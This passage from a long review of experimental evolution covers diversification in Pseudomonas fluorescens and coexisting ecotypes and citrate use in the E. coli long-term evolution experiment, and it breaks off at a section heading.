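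An earlier survey of 26 independent wrinkly spreaders had found mutations in only three regulatory pathways. Lind, Farr and Rainey (2015), in *Experimental evolution reveals hidden diversity in evolutionary pathways*, asked whether wrinkly spreaders could evolve only through these pathways or whether they also evolved through others, but rarely. They deleted all three pathways from the ancestor, which did not harm it, and started 200 still populations from the altered strain. After six days, 91 of them contained wrinkly spreaders, whereas populations started from the normal ancestor all contain them by day 3.

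The 91 new mutants had reached the wrinkly form by 13 different routes, ten requiring one mutation and three requiring two or more. When rare among smooth cells, the reconstructed single mutants had an advantage of 0.28 to 0.59 per generation, so the ratio of wrinkly to smooth cells grew by roughly 30 to 80 per cent each generation. Mutants from the usual pathways had similarly large advantages. In direct contests with one of the fittest usual wrinkly spreaders, seven of 13 reconstructed strains did significantly worse and one did better. Lower fitness therefore explains at most part of the pattern.

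The better explanation is that random mutation produces some changes more easily than others. In the three usual pathways, another protein or part of the enzyme itself inhibits the enzyme, and a great many mutations can disable that inhibition. The most common new route, found in 43 of the 91 mutants, also involved damage to what looks like a built-in inhibitor. Most of the other new routes required a more specific change, such as one that made a gene more active or fused it to its neighbour. Lind, Libby and colleagues (2019) later modelled the three usual pathways mathematically in *Predicting mutational routes to new adaptive phenotypes*, to predict how often evolution would follow each one.

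### Rafts that keep sinking

Fuzzy spreaders depend on oxygen, so they should not thrive at the bottom of the vial, the part farthest from the air. Yet they gather there, and for years researchers took it to be their niche. Ferguson, Bertels and Rainey (2013), in *Adaptive Divergence in Experimental Populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens*, investigated by sequencing a fuzzy spreader's genome and found a change of one DNA letter in a gene they called *fuzY*. The gene encodes an enzyme that probably modifies the sugar chains on the cell's outer surface.

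Putting the same change into the ancestor made it fuzzy, as did deleting *fuzY*. The team collected 112 fuzzy or fuzzy-like strains from separate vials and found *fuzY* mutations in 92 of them, including all 88 with the typical appearance. Cells without a working enzyme clump together.

Time-lapse photography showed that the clumping fuzzy spreader cells began growing at the surface, around the edge of the liquid, where they formed small rafts. The rafts spread until they became too heavy and sank, forming the deposit at the bottom, and new rafts took their place. Kuśmierska and Spiers call the fuzzy spreader a failed mat-former.

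Ferguson and colleagues proposed a cycle to explain how all three types persist. Smooth cells use up the oxygen, which favours wrinkly spreaders. These dominate the surface for several days until their mat collapses, and fuzzy spreaders then occupy the open surface for as long as their rafts hold. The rafts take oxygen from the smooth cells, which cannot attach to them. Eventually wrinkly spreaders form a new mat. Fuzzy and wrinkly spreaders would therefore use the surface at different times, each depending on the other's structure failing. The team calls this a working model, and it fits the invasion tests, in which the fuzzy type could not establish itself while wrinkly spreaders were common.

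*Observing bacteria through the lens of social evolution* describes cheats, mutants that invade a mat without making any of the polymer that holds it together. As the cheats multiply, the mat weakens and sinks, which may add to the turnover at the surface.

Adapting to one of these ways of life changes which mutations are useful later. Ferguson and colleagues grew 56 fuzzy strains in still broth, moving them to fresh vials every three days. All but three of the strains produced wrinkly-looking descendants within four transfers, but most of these made feeble mats because *fuzY* was still broken. In competition with a reference wrinkly spreader, one feeble-mat strain had a fitness of 0.80, compared with 0.97 for a normal wrinkly spreader. Two of the fuzzy strains repeatedly produced descendants with strong mats. The team sequenced 39 of these descendants and found that a further mutation had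 repaired *fuzY* in every one. A fuzzy lineage therefore needs two mutations to make a strong mat, which the ancestor could do with one.

### No slowdown to reverse

Rainey and Travisano took a bacterium from a leaf and put it into a glass vial without first evolving it in broth until its fitness gains slowed, so they had not shown that their ancestor was on a plateau. They also tracked the proportions of colony types rather than fitness over time. Their experiment shows that ecological opportunity drives diversification, but not that diversification speeds up adaptation that has slowed.

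A recently introduced strain is probably far from its optimum, so it may be able to improve a lot even without new niches. The wrinkly spreader's quick success is therefore poor evidence about a population that has already used up its easy improvements.

The evidence is much stronger for a restart in another sense, in which new kinds of mutation become beneficial. Wrinkly mutations give a large advantage in still broth but are neutral or harmful in shaken broth. Researchers have identified the genes these mutations affect, put the mutations into the ancestor one at a time and measured the results. Few other cases connect a new niche to newly beneficial mutations so directly.

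To test for a speed-up, someone would have to evolve populations in shaken broth until their fitness gains had clearly slowed, then stop shaking half of them and compare the two sets. Rainey and Travisano did something similar when they returned populations to still vials, but after only a week of shaking. Researchers later varied food supply, disturbance and prior adaptation in experiments with the same bacterium, and Brockhurst and colleagues varied which niches were already occupied. All of these can affect how much a population diversifies.

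### Evolution after the first few days

Rainey's group has since revised the account of how wrinkly spreaders colonize the surface. In *Context-Dependent Adaptation in Structured Environments*, Karita, Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) found that wrinkly mutants often fail to establish when they start alone and at low density, but that adding ancestral cells rescues them. Microscopy and simulations indicated that the ancestors settle at the surface first and form a scaffold on which new wrinkly mutants arise and attach. The ancestors later disperse, and the mutants remain.

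This fits the older results better than it seems to, because the wrinkly spreaders that quickly formed mats on their own had generally started from dense cultures, and the invading wrinkly cells in the 1998 tests were surrounded by ancestors. A mutation can therefore suit a niche very well and still fail if its carriers arrive in small numbers without the resident cells that prepare the niche for them.

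*No lone winners* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, explains that many different mat-forming mutants can coexist in one population as the ancestors gradually leave, rather than the best mutant displacing the others. The mutants still compete. Spiers cites studies in which wrinkly spreaders that arose later were fitter than earlier ones, while diversity among them declined as the mat aged. Adaptation apparently continued inside the new niche, at least for a few days.

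Smooth cells evolve too, although their colonies don't show it. *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* (2025) reports mutations in smooth types, many of which affected a protein that senses chemicals. The same gene mutated repeatedly in separate populations, so these changes were probably adaptations to life in the broth.

Matela, Siatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversification of Pseudomonas fluorescens maintained by multi-niche selection within biofilms*, found a clearer case in a different set-up. American secondary school pupils grew many of the SBW25 populations, in tubes containing a plastic bead. Each day they moved the bead to a tube with a fresh one, so bacteria survived only if they could leave the old bead and settle on the new one. Wrinkly and fuzzy types evolved again, and the sequenced strains had mutations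 in the same pathways as in still broth. The wrinkly form evidently has an advantage wherever attachment helps bacteria survive, even in tubes that the pupils kept moving to let in air.

The team then ran eight populations for 15 days, or about 93 generations, and sequenced whole populations instead of relying on colony shape. At the end, at least 90 per cent of colonies in every population were still smooth. But every population contained mutants in a gene that the team named *bmo*, at a combined frequency of more than 16 per cent. These mutants look like the ancestor but differ in how they move and stick to surfaces. They compete as generalists with both the ancestor and the specialists.

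Counting only colony shapes would have missed most of this adaptation. The same may be true of the shaken vials in 1998, where the colonies stayed uniform. Rainey and Travisano considered that unseen sweeps might be taking place there, and their colony counts could not rule this out, so the population may have kept adapting even though it did not split into the familiar types.

These experiments all lasted days or a few weeks. Loukas Theodosiou, in Rainey's group, has built a culture system that continually renews the food without disturbing the layers of a still tube. Andy Farr has made a library of ancestors with DNA barcodes, short sequences that let researchers follow the descendants of each founding cell. The group plans to use both to track the radiation over weeks, and hopes to see whether the three types keep displacing one another in turn.

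## The long-term E. coli experiment: coexisting types that keep evolving

*Pseudomonas* diversifies in a glass vial within days, but those experiments are too short to show what coexisting types do over thousands of generations, as the LTEE can. Lenski designed the LTEE to leave little room for different ways of life, yet most of its twelve populations have split into clades that evolve side by side.

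### Large and small colonies

The best-known pair, called L and S after their large and small colonies, lives in Ara−2, the second of the six populations that began with cells unable to use arabinose. Daniel Rozen and Lenski described the pair in *Dynamics of a Balanced Polymorphism* (2000). A polymorphism is the presence of two or more heritable forms in one population. By generation 6,000, S made up 11 per cent of the cells. Over some 14,000 generations its share swung between about 10 and 85 per cent, but neither type died out.

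L grew about 20 per cent faster than S on fresh glucose. If that were the only difference between them, S would multiply only about 46-fold while L multiplied a hundredfold, and a population that started half and half would be 99 per cent L after six days. But S increased relative to L late in the daily cycle, once the glucose had run out. Rozen and Lenski tested S in medium that L had already used and found that S was living on nutrients L had left behind. In mixtures, S increased when it was rare and decreased when it was common, with a balance near 61 per cent S.

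The main leftover is acetate. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* describes S as a specialist both in eating acetate and in surviving stationary phase, the hours between the end of growth and the next transfer. The clones used in that study, from generation 6,500, balanced at only 15 to 21 per cent S, so the balance point differs a good deal between pairs of clones.

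L might have produced small-colony mutants repeatedly, so colony size alone can't show that S is a single old lineage. Rozen, Schneider and Lenski, in *Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli. XIII*, investigated the pair's ancestry by comparing the positions of mobile DNA in the genomes of different clones. Later sequencing places the split at around generation 6,000, and both lineages have survived since.

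### Two trade-offs and a test

The metabolic constraints that Huang and colleagues used to explain coexistence come from earlier work on L and S. Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, wrote them as two inequalities. For a strain with growth rate λ on glucose,

j ≥ α(λ − λ₀) when λ is above λ₀, and T ≥ β/(λ_C − λ).

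Here j is the rate at which the strain excretes acetate, and T is the lag, the time it needs to start growing on acetate after the glucose runs out. Below the threshold λ₀, a strain doesn't need to excrete acetate. At the critical rate λ_C, the lag becomes infinite, and each time a strain halves its distance from λ_C, its shortest possible lag doubles. Other researchers had already measured the constants in a different strain of *E. coli*.

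In simulations, two strains that both grew more slowly than the threshold λ₀ never coexisted, because there was no acetate to share. Faster strains often did. Since selection in the LTEE favours fast growth on glucose, Mukherjee and colleagues expect the populations to evolve into the range where coexistence is possible, so adapting to glucose would itself create the acetate niche.

The team then measured the real strains. L grew faster on glucose and excreted more acetate, as the first trade-off requires. The flasks contain too little acetate to measure the lag accurately, so the researchers added much more, and L took longer than S to switch to it. Mixtures that started with L and S at ratios of 10:1, 1:1 or 1:10 all settled into stable coexistence after several days.

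The researchers next added about 36 molecules of acetate for every molecule of glucose, and L died out. S no longer needed L to supply its acetate, so a shortage of L no longer held S back. L also died out when they replaced glucose with glycerol, on which the cells excrete no acetate. But L grows more slowly than S on glycerol, so it would probably have lost to S there regardless of acetate's role. The added-acetate result is easier to interpret because the glucose stayed the same.

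S needed more than one mutation to enter its niche. *Epistasis and allele specificity in the emergence of a stable polymorphism* (2014) reports that three mutations in regulatory genes were together sufficient for the lineage to invade and then coexist. The exact versions of the mutated genes also mattered. In *Pseudomonas*, a single mutation can turn a smooth cell into a wrinkly spreader, and many different mutations can do this. The acetate niche may therefore have been empty for some time before a cell had the right combination of mutations. However, when researchers have removed one ecotype from a population, the remaining cells have evolved a replacement.

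The trade-off model is better at explaining why both types persist than why they keep changing. Once the simulation had settled on a stable pair of strains, only strains almost identical to those two could invade. But real L and S cells kept acquiring mutations that spread, so some of these mutations presumably improved traits the model leaves out, such as survival without food.

### A balance that keeps moving

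According to Huang and colleagues, L and S kept their main characteristics while continuing to evolve. Le Gac and colleagues (2012) compared which genes each type used and which foods it could grow on at different times. They found that both types changed throughout, and that L gradually became able to use more of the foods that S used.

They also revived frozen clones from different generations, which could never have met in the flask, and tested whether each type could invade the other. L and S clones from the same generation generally did better when rare, as coexistence requires. Across generations, L clones could invade both earlier and later S clones, but S clones could invade only earlier L clones. If S had stopped evolving, it would eventually have been unable to recover in the L population after becoming rare by chance. The two types seem to have kept coexisting because S kept adapting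 as L moved into its niche.

Wong and Good (2026) note similar shifts in other natural and experimental populations, where ecotypes coexist in the short term but the balance between them changes as their descendants gain mutations. They add that theorists still understand this process poorly.

### Sequencing all twelve populations

For years nobody knew whether Ara−2 was unusual. *The dynamics of molecular evolution over 60,000 generations* (2017), by Benjamin Good, Michael McDonald and colleagues, showed that it was not. They sequenced DNA from every LTEE population every 500 generations, or about 120 samples per population. In nine of the twelve populations, they found two clades that had coexisted, often for tens of thousands of generations. New mutations continued to sweep through each clade.

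Researchers infer these clades from mutations whose frequencies change together. They have to do this because sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments from many cells at once, which shows how common each mutation is but rarely which mutations share a cell. If one clade grows from 40 to 55 per cent of the population, all the mutations that its members share become more common by 15 percentage points, while those confined to the rival clade become less common.

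Li and Barton (2024), in *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, built a method on this idea. For each pair of mutations, they multiply the two changes in frequency between consecutive samples, then add up the products over time, giving less weight to noisy measurements. A positive total suggests that the mutations belong to the same clade, and a negative total suggests that they belong to competing clades. When they applied the method to the LTEE, they found possible clades that earlier analyses had not described, so the exact number of coexisting groups remains uncertain.

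If a clade makes up 30 per cent of the population, a mutation within it that rises to 30 per cent of the population and stays there has spread through the whole clade, which is as far as it could spread, even though it may look like a failure.

Li and Barton think that clonal interference alone hardly explains coexistence for more than 10,000 generations, and a rough calculation supports them. A clade with a constant 1 per cent advantage goes from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 1,300 generations. For that to take 10,000 generations, the average advantage would have to be only about 0.13 per cent. Two clades that were each gaining beneficial mutations would be unlikely to stay so closely matched by luck, and even less likely to do so in nine populations out of twelve. An advantage for whichever clade is rarer would keep them together without requiring such a close match.

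### Ara−1, where one clade died out

Coexistence can also collapse, as it did in the population Ara−1. Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick (2015), in *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, tracked 42 mutations through its first 20,000 generations. Most of the successful mutations took over within a few thousand generations, but between generations 5,000 and 15,000, two clades coexisted for more than 6,000 generations.

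One clade carried an early mutation in the gene *rpsA*, the other an early mutation in *gltB*. The *rpsA* clade was in the majority by generation 8,000 and kept its lead for most of the next few thousand generations. Between about generations 11,000 and 13,000, it crashed and recovered sharply. It then crashed again and was extinct by generation 15,000.

Maddamsetti and colleagues revived clones of both clades and had them compete for six days from three starting proportions. Clones from generation 7,500 differed by at least nine mutations, yet they were equally fit at every proportion, within the accuracy of the test. An effect of 1 per cent or less could have escaped notice. By generation 10,000 the result had changed:

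| Starting share of the *gltB* clone | Its fitness advantage over the *rpsA* clone |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 0.9% |

The *gltB* clone won at all three proportions, but by less as it became more common, so its takeover would slow down as it went on. If the trend continues beyond 90 per cent, the *rpsA* clone could persist only at less than 5 per cent of the population, yet its clade made up roughly half of the population at the time. Maddamsetti and colleagues were not surprised by the mismatch, since they had tested a single clone from each of two varied clades that were still evolving. The experiment does not show exactly what kept the clades balanced before the takeover, and researchers do not know what the two clades did differently in the flask. One might have specialized in plentiful glucose and the other in scarce glucose, or one might have fed on the other's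 waste.

The *gltB* lineage gained at least 14 mutations before it drove the competing lineage extinct. Maddamsetti and colleagues suggest that this might be an example of "failed speciation". Under one definition, two bacterial types become separate species once a sweep in one can no longer eliminate the other, and these clades had not reached that point. The outcome also fits the theory of Good, Martis and Hallatschek, in which general improvements can end a split between types that still compete for much the same food.

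In Ara−1, counting only the mutations that reached every cell in the population could falsely suggest that adaptation had restarted. The count would barely change for thousands of generations while the two clades coexisted. When the *rpsA* clade disappeared, all the mutations already shared by the winning clade would reach 100 per cent together. A graph would show a plateau followed by what looked like a burst of adaptation, although the mutations had been spreading within the winning clade all along.

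### How little it takes

Long coexistence in nine flasks would be less surprising if small genetic differences often gave rare types an advantage. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, looked for such effects among mutations that spread in the first few thousand generations of the LTEE. Biologists had treated these mutations as equally beneficial at any frequency.

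The team chose five mutations and used strains of the LTEE ancestor carrying each mutation alone and every pair of mutations. They gave competing strains red or yellow fluorescent proteins so that a machine could count the cells one by one, and mixed them with the strain of interest at about 1, 20, 80 or 99 per cent. After two daily cycles, the results showed that fitness depended on frequency in about 80 per cent of the strain pairs. In most cases the fitter strain lost some of its advantage as it became common, but two pairs showed the opposite pattern.

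A shrinking advantage does not by itself allow two strains to coexist. The fitter strain may still win, but more slowly. In the team's simulations, these effects typically delayed a complete takeover by hundreds of generations. For stable coexistence, the advantage has to reverse, so that each strain gains when rare. This happened in at least two pairs, each made up of a strain with two mutations and its immediate parent, which had only one of them. Ascensao and colleagues inferred from short competitions that these pairs could coexist, but did not follow them for thousands of generations.

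Part of the frequency dependence can arise from the way a faster strain uses up the glucose. In the team's simplest model, both strains grow at constant rates until the food is gone. The mutant's gain over one daily cycle is

s = T(r_m − r_a), where T = (1/r) ln(R₀/(an₀) + 1).

The mutant and the ancestor grow at rates r_m and r_a, and r is the rate of whichever is in the majority. R₀ is the initial amount of glucose, n₀ is the starting number of majority cells, and a is the amount of glucose needed to make each new majority cell. The gain s is the change in the natural logarithm of the ratio of mutants to ancestors.

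Suppose the ancestor grows at a rate of 1 per hour, the mutant at 1.1, and the glucose allows a hundredfold increase in the population. When ancestors dominate, the glucose lasts 4.6 hours, and the ratio of mutants to ancestors rises by about 58 per cent. When mutants dominate, the glucose lasts only 4.2 hours, so the ratio rises by only about 52 per cent.

But depletion alone cannot make the faster strain lose. T is always positive, so s has the same sign as the difference in growth rates, whatever the mixture. The two pairs that could coexist must therefore interact in some other way. They might change the medium in ways that affect each other, for example, but Ascensao and colleagues did not identify a mechanism.

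Their measurements through the day also show that depletion explains only part of the effect. Mutants usually started more slowly than the ancestor and pulled ahead between three and six hours after the transfer. During those hours they did best when mutants were common, but later they did best when ancestors were common. For some mutants these effects cancelled out by the end of the day. The abstract of the February 2026 revision, on the LTEE's publication list, no longer attributes a substantial part of the effect to depletion. It describes the daily result as a balance between opposing effects at different stages of growth.

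These experiments suggest that coexistence can begin more easily than one would expect from the LTEE's design. But it may not survive the two types' later improvements, as the extinction of the *rpsA* clade illustrates.

### Did coexistence restart adaptation?

Good and colleagues found continued adaptation in the LTEE "despite a declining rate of fitness gain". Sweeps continued while fitness rose ever more slowly, but accounts of the experiment often don't distinguish between the two.

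The evidence for continuing sweeps is strong. Good and colleagues saw them in populations with coexisting clades over tens of thousands of generations, and Ara−2 and Ara−1 showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The measured rate of genome change depends on what one counts. The almost steady rate reported in *Dynamics of genetic variation in transcription factors* is based on adding up the frequencies of all mutations in a population. For example, three mutations carried by every cell and one carried by 40 per cent of cells give a total of 3.4. This total includes harmless mutations that spread alongside useful ones.

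However, a doctoral thesis by Tanush Jagdish (2023), which the LTEE lists among its publications, found that beneficial mutations became fixed, meaning they spread to every cell, much less often in a population that had already adapted for more than 30,000 generations. Fitness still rose in step with these fixations. This is compatible with steady genetic change, because a mutation can add to the total without reaching every cell or being beneficial. But steady genetic change alone does not show that adaptation continues undiminished.

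Showing that coexistence caused the sweeps is much harder. Mutations swept quickly through Ara−1 both before its two clades formed and after one died out, so sweeps do not require a split. In Ara−2, the mutation rate rose sharply around generation 2,500, long before L and S separated, and this alone could have kept new mutations coming. Types coexisted for a long time in nine populations, which leaves at most three for comparison.

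The L and S pair is well suited to testing whether the new niche made new kinds of mutation beneficial, because L stayed largely in the old glucose niche while S moved into the new one. The gene-disruption survey in *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* used clones of both from less than 500 generations after the split. Beneficial disruptions had much larger effects in the ancestor than in either descendant, as expected when adaptation has slowed. The effects were also larger in S than in L. The paper's explanation is that S had only begun to exploit acetate, so it had more left to improve.

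Some details support that explanation. The researchers tested the L and S mutants together in the same flasks, so differences in the surroundings could not account for the result. Disrupting *trkH* or *ybbN* helped S but not L or the ancestor. However, both genes also mutated repeatedly in other LTEE populations, which makes it doubtful that they reflect S's niche in particular. The mutations also tended to have larger effects in whichever type was in the minority, and S made up only about a sixth of the mixture, so some of its apparent room for improvement may have come from being rare. The result is good evidence that different mutations were beneficial to L and S, but weaker evidence that the acetate niche was the reason.

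Even if the explanation is right, S's opportunities to adapt, though better than L's, were still much poorer than the original ancestor's. Experiments that disrupt genes also miss subtler mutations, which may be the kind that help cells adapt to a new diet.

The claim that coexistence made fitness rise faster has the least support. Testing it requires fitness measurements from before and after the split. The invasion tests by Le Gac and colleagues come closest, because they used clones from several generations. They show whether an S clone could invade a population of older or younger L cells, but not how fast S was improving, and they include no comparable series from before the split. A type could also invade because its competitor had changed, for instance by excreting more acetate.

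The standard fitness series cannot fill the gap for Ara−2, because the nine populations that Lenski and colleagues followed to generation 60,000 do not include it. According to notes on the LTEE's website, some Ara−2 cells from generation 20,000 onward no longer form colonies on the indicator plates, so a count would miss them and distort the result. Ara+6 dropped out of the series for a similar reason. The third missing population is Ara−3, the citrate user.

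The curve most often cited for the LTEE thus leaves out the two best-studied cases of diversification, but it does include other diversified populations. Nine of the twelve populations had long-coexisting clades, and the curve omits three populations, so at least six of the nine it includes must have had such clades. Their fitness still followed the slowing power law. A large and lasting acceleration in most of them should have bent the curve upwards, but no such bend appeared.

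A smaller or briefer acceleration could have escaped notice. The populations split at different times, so an average over all of them would blur any short burst. Competition against the ancestor may also miss progress against a coexisting ecotype. Ascensao and colleagues tested whether they could predict how two strains would compete from how each performed against a third. For several combinations, the prediction was off by around 20 per cent, in one direction or the other.

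Comparing populations with each other can also be misleading. Ascensao, Yu and Hallatschek (2026) estimated how strongly chance affected reproduction in Ara−2 and Ara+2 over 50,000 generations. After roughly the first 2,000 generations, chance became much more important in Ara−2 than in Ara+2. A new beneficial mutation of a given size is now about twice as likely to survive its early, vulnerable period in Ara+2 as in Ara−2. If Ara−2 adapted more slowly, diversification would not necessarily be the cause, and if the two adapted at the same pace, diversification might still be helping Ara−2 by offsetting the stronger effect of chance.

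Researchers could use the frozen samples to test directly whether the acetate niche sped up adaptation. They could revive S clones from successive generations and have each compete against an earlier S clone, in flasks where L makes up a fixed share of the cells. They could do the same for L, and for clones from the thousands of generations before the split. Labeling the cells with fluorescent proteins would avoid the problem with the plates, since a machine can count labeled cells without growing colonies. If S improved faster in its first few thousand generations than its ancestors had just before the split, and faster than L over the same period, that would be good evidence that the niche sped up adaptation.

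## Citrate use in E. coli: a mutation that opened a new resource

Ara−3 is the LTEE population that came closest to a true restart. After more than 30,000 generations on glucose, some of its cells evolved the ability to grow on citrate, and the population became several times larger. Biologists call this a key innovation, a new ability that opens an ecological opportunity and lets a lineage diversify.

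### A food the cells could not take in

Each litre of LTEE medium contains 1,700 micromoles of citrate and only 139 of glucose. Both molecules have six carbon atoms, so the citrate holds about twelve times as much carbon. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) traces the recipe to the microbiologist Bernard Davis, who developed the medium around 1950 to find mutants that could not make some essential nutrient. Davis killed the normal, growing cells with penicillin, and the citrate was there to make the penicillin work faster, not as food. Later laboratories kept his recipe. Citrate also keeps iron dissolved in a form that *E. coli* can absorb, but far less of it would be enough for that.

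*E. coli* can process citrate inside the cell, where it is a normal intermediate in respiration. It also has a gene, *citT*, for a transporter that can bring citrate in from outside, but it switches this gene on only when there is no oxygen, and the LTEE flasks contain oxygen. The inability to grow on citrate in air is so stable that microbiologists use it to identify the species. Before the LTEE, they had reported only one spontaneous mutant without this limitation.

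In January 2003 a researcher noticed that the Ara−3 flask was unusually cloudy, a sign of many more cells. Contaminating bacteria had caused every earlier case, so the team discarded the culture and restarted the population from cells frozen at generation 33,000. In April the flask turned cloudy again, eventually about ten times as cloudy as the others. This time the team tested whether the cells could grow on citrate. None of the colonies tested from 8 April could, but 70 to 97 per cent of those from the following days could. The citrate users carried mutations known only from Ara−3, which ruled out contamination.

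Blount then searched 1,280 clones from frozen samples. The earliest citrate users came from generation 31,500, when they made up about 0.5 per cent of the population. Their share reached 19 per cent by generation 32,500 but fell to about 1 per cent at generation 33,000, just before they took over. The fall was probably due to clonal interference, in which a cell that could not use citrate gained a mutation that helped it compete for glucose, and its descendants nearly crowded out the first citrate users before one of the citrate users also improved.

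### A gene behind a new switch

*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) divides the evolution of citrate use into three stages. First, mutations make the trait possible (potentiation). A further mutation then produces it in a weak form (actualization), and later mutations make it useful (refinement).

Actualization is the easiest to study. All nine citrate users that the team sequenced had extra copies of a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters that includes *citT*. The cell starts reading a gene at a piece of DNA called a promoter. The duplication placed one copy of *citT* behind the promoter of a neighbouring gene, *rnk*, and that promoter is active when oxygen is present. The cell could already make a working citrate transporter, and the duplication let it do so when oxygen was present.

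To test this explanation, Blount and colleagues put the *rnk* promoter in front of *citT* in a clone from generation 32,000 that could not use citrate. The altered cells could use citrate, but only weakly. They took more than 60 hours to start growing on it after the glucose ran out, whereas researchers dilute the LTEE cultures every 24 hours. Even so, the altered cells had an advantage of about 1 per cent over their parent, presumably because they took up a little citrate each day.

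For each citrate molecule the transporter brings in, it sends out succinate or a similar molecule that the cell could have used as food. At least two changes during refinement helped. The number of copies of the rearranged segment rose, reaching nine in one clone, before settling at four in later generations. Another mutation switched on *dctA*, a gene for a transporter that brings succinate back in, so the cell can exchange it for more citrate.

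Researchers disagree about which change set off the population boom. Blount and colleagues favoured the extra copies, because adding many copies to a strain that did not use citrate made it grow about as well as a strong citrate user from generation 33,000. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, credit *dctA*, based on later experiments. In either case, citrate use improved rapidly. Users from generation 31,500 hardly grew on citrate for many hours after the glucose ran out, while those from generation 33,000, less than eight months of daily transfers later, switched to it almost at once.

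### Replaying the population's history

Citrate use may have taken so long to evolve only because it required an extremely rare mutation that was equally likely at any time. Alternatively, earlier mutations in Ara−3 may have made citrate use more likely to evolve. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in a 2008 paper, reprinted in Blount's thesis, by reviving clones from many points in the population's history and letting each evolve again.

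| Set-up | Trials | Trials that produced citrate users |
|---|---|---|
| Populations kept under LTEE conditions for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 |
| About 390 million cells on each citrate plate, for 59 days | 340 | 5 |
| 10 to 20 billion cells on each citrate plate, for 45 days | 2,800 | 8 |

All 17 successes came from the 2,360 trials that started with clones from generation 20,000 or later. The other 852 trials, which started with the ancestor or clones from up to generation 15,000, produced none. The largest experiment gave the weakest statistical support (p = 0.08), mainly because two of its eight successes came from a clone as early as generation 20,000. Together, the three experiments strongly favour the explanation based on history.

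The trait was hard to evolve even with a favourable history. In clones that had already produced citrate users, the estimated rate of mutation to citrate use was about 0.7 per trillion cells per generation. A typical change to one particular DNA letter is several hundred times as likely. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, so the ancestor's rate was too low to measure. The later clones did not mutate faster in general, so their earlier mutations must have had a more specific effect.

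Sequencing showed that three clades had coexisted in Ara−3 for more than 10,000 generations before citrate use appeared. In the clade where it evolved, 8 of the 37 clones that researchers had tested and classified produced citrate users in the replays, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 in the other two. Blount and colleagues inferred that at least two earlier mutations mattered, one shared by all three clades and one confined to the successful clade. They also put many copies of the rearranged *citT* segment into the ancestor and a clone from each clade. All four strains could then grow on citrate, but only the one from the successful clade did so quickly and consistently.

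### Why the first step kept failing

Leon and colleagues asked what would have happened if the *citT* rearrangement had occurred earlier. They inserted a single active copy of the gene into the ancestor and a range of later strains, then had each altered strain compete against a matching strain without it. Along the lineage that eventually evolved citrate use, the effect changed several times:

| Strains | Effect of active *citT* on fitness |
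|---|---|
| Ancestor and early clones | +1.7% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Generation 29,000 onward | +2.4% |

The first step therefore probably gave a small advantage at the very start, though the measured advantage is barely distinguishable from zero. It had to compete with mutations that brought much larger gains on glucose. A mutant that starts as one cell in five million with a 1.7 per cent advantage needs about 1,300 generations to make up half the population, roughly six times as long as a rival with a 10 per cent advantage. Weak citrate users would usually have disappeared before they could gain a second mutation that made citrate a useful food source.

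The first step, activating *citT*, was often harmful if it came later. It reduced fitness in 11 of the 23 additional strains that Leon and colleagues tested, and by more than 20 per cent in five of those. Two of the worst affected strains, which the team examined further, took much longer to start growing each day. Adaptation to glucose had apparently changed the cells' metabolism in ways that made the active transporter harmful.

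Further mutations removed the conflict. One, in the gene *gltA*, increased the flow of carbon into respiration and improved growth on acetate. When researchers removed this mutation from the earliest known citrate user, the *citT* duplication became highly harmful. Adapting to acetate thus helped prepare the lineage to use citrate.

By generation 29,000, the remaining mutations that improved growth on glucose brought smaller gains than earlier ones had. Leon and colleagues estimate that the first step towards citrate use now gave a larger benefit than a typical successful mutation. If they are right, the slowdown in adaptation helped to open the new niche, because a weak ability to use citrate no longer had to compete with large improvements in growth on glucose. Their estimate of this competition comes from models fitted to fitness and genome data, so it is less direct than their measurements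 of *citT*. The margin may also have been narrow, since the first step raised fitness by only 0.9 per cent when they repeated the test in a sample of the whole population from generation 31,000.

### Adapting to citrate

Once the lineage could live on citrate, some of its earlier adaptations became harmful. A second mutation in *gltA* lowered the activity that the first had raised. A mutation in *aceA* shut down a metabolic pathway that an earlier mutation had made more active. These reversals are the clearest evidence in the LTEE that a new niche made new kinds of mutation beneficial, because researchers can link them to the new diet.

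By generation 36,000, many citrate users had a defect in the DNA repair gene *mutS*, and their genomes began to accumulate mutations much faster. Leon and colleagues suggest that the many new ways to improve growth on citrate favoured a high mutation rate. But other LTEE populations evolved high mutation rates without a new food. The faster genome change in Ara−3 is also not good evidence of faster adaptation.

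Fitness very probably rose faster for a while. Citrate users went from undetected in a sample of colonies to a large majority within days, whereas a mutation that raised fitness on glucose by 2 per cent would have needed about a thousand generations to become common. But researchers have not tracked fitness on one scale from well before the innovation to well after it. Improvement on citrate also began from almost nothing, and Fisher's geometric model predicts large early gains from such a start, followed by another slowdown.

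Citrate was a difficult food even for E. coli that could use it. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020) describes two sets of populations founded from citrate users, which evolved for 2,500 generations, one set in the usual medium and the other in medium without glucose. According to the abstract on the LTEE's publication list, separate populations acquired many of the same kinds of mutation, and several gained extra copies of a region containing the gene *maeA*. Yet some populations and clones appeared to lose fitness, and many cells died. The team suggests that the bacterium's physiology remained poorly suited to growth on citrate.

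The apparent losses of fitness are less certain than the genetic changes. Peer reviewers of *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* were surprised that the team had judged performance by the cloudiness of cultures instead of running the standard competitions. Cloudiness depends on cell size as well as cell number, and dead cells can distort the measurement.

### The non-users that stayed

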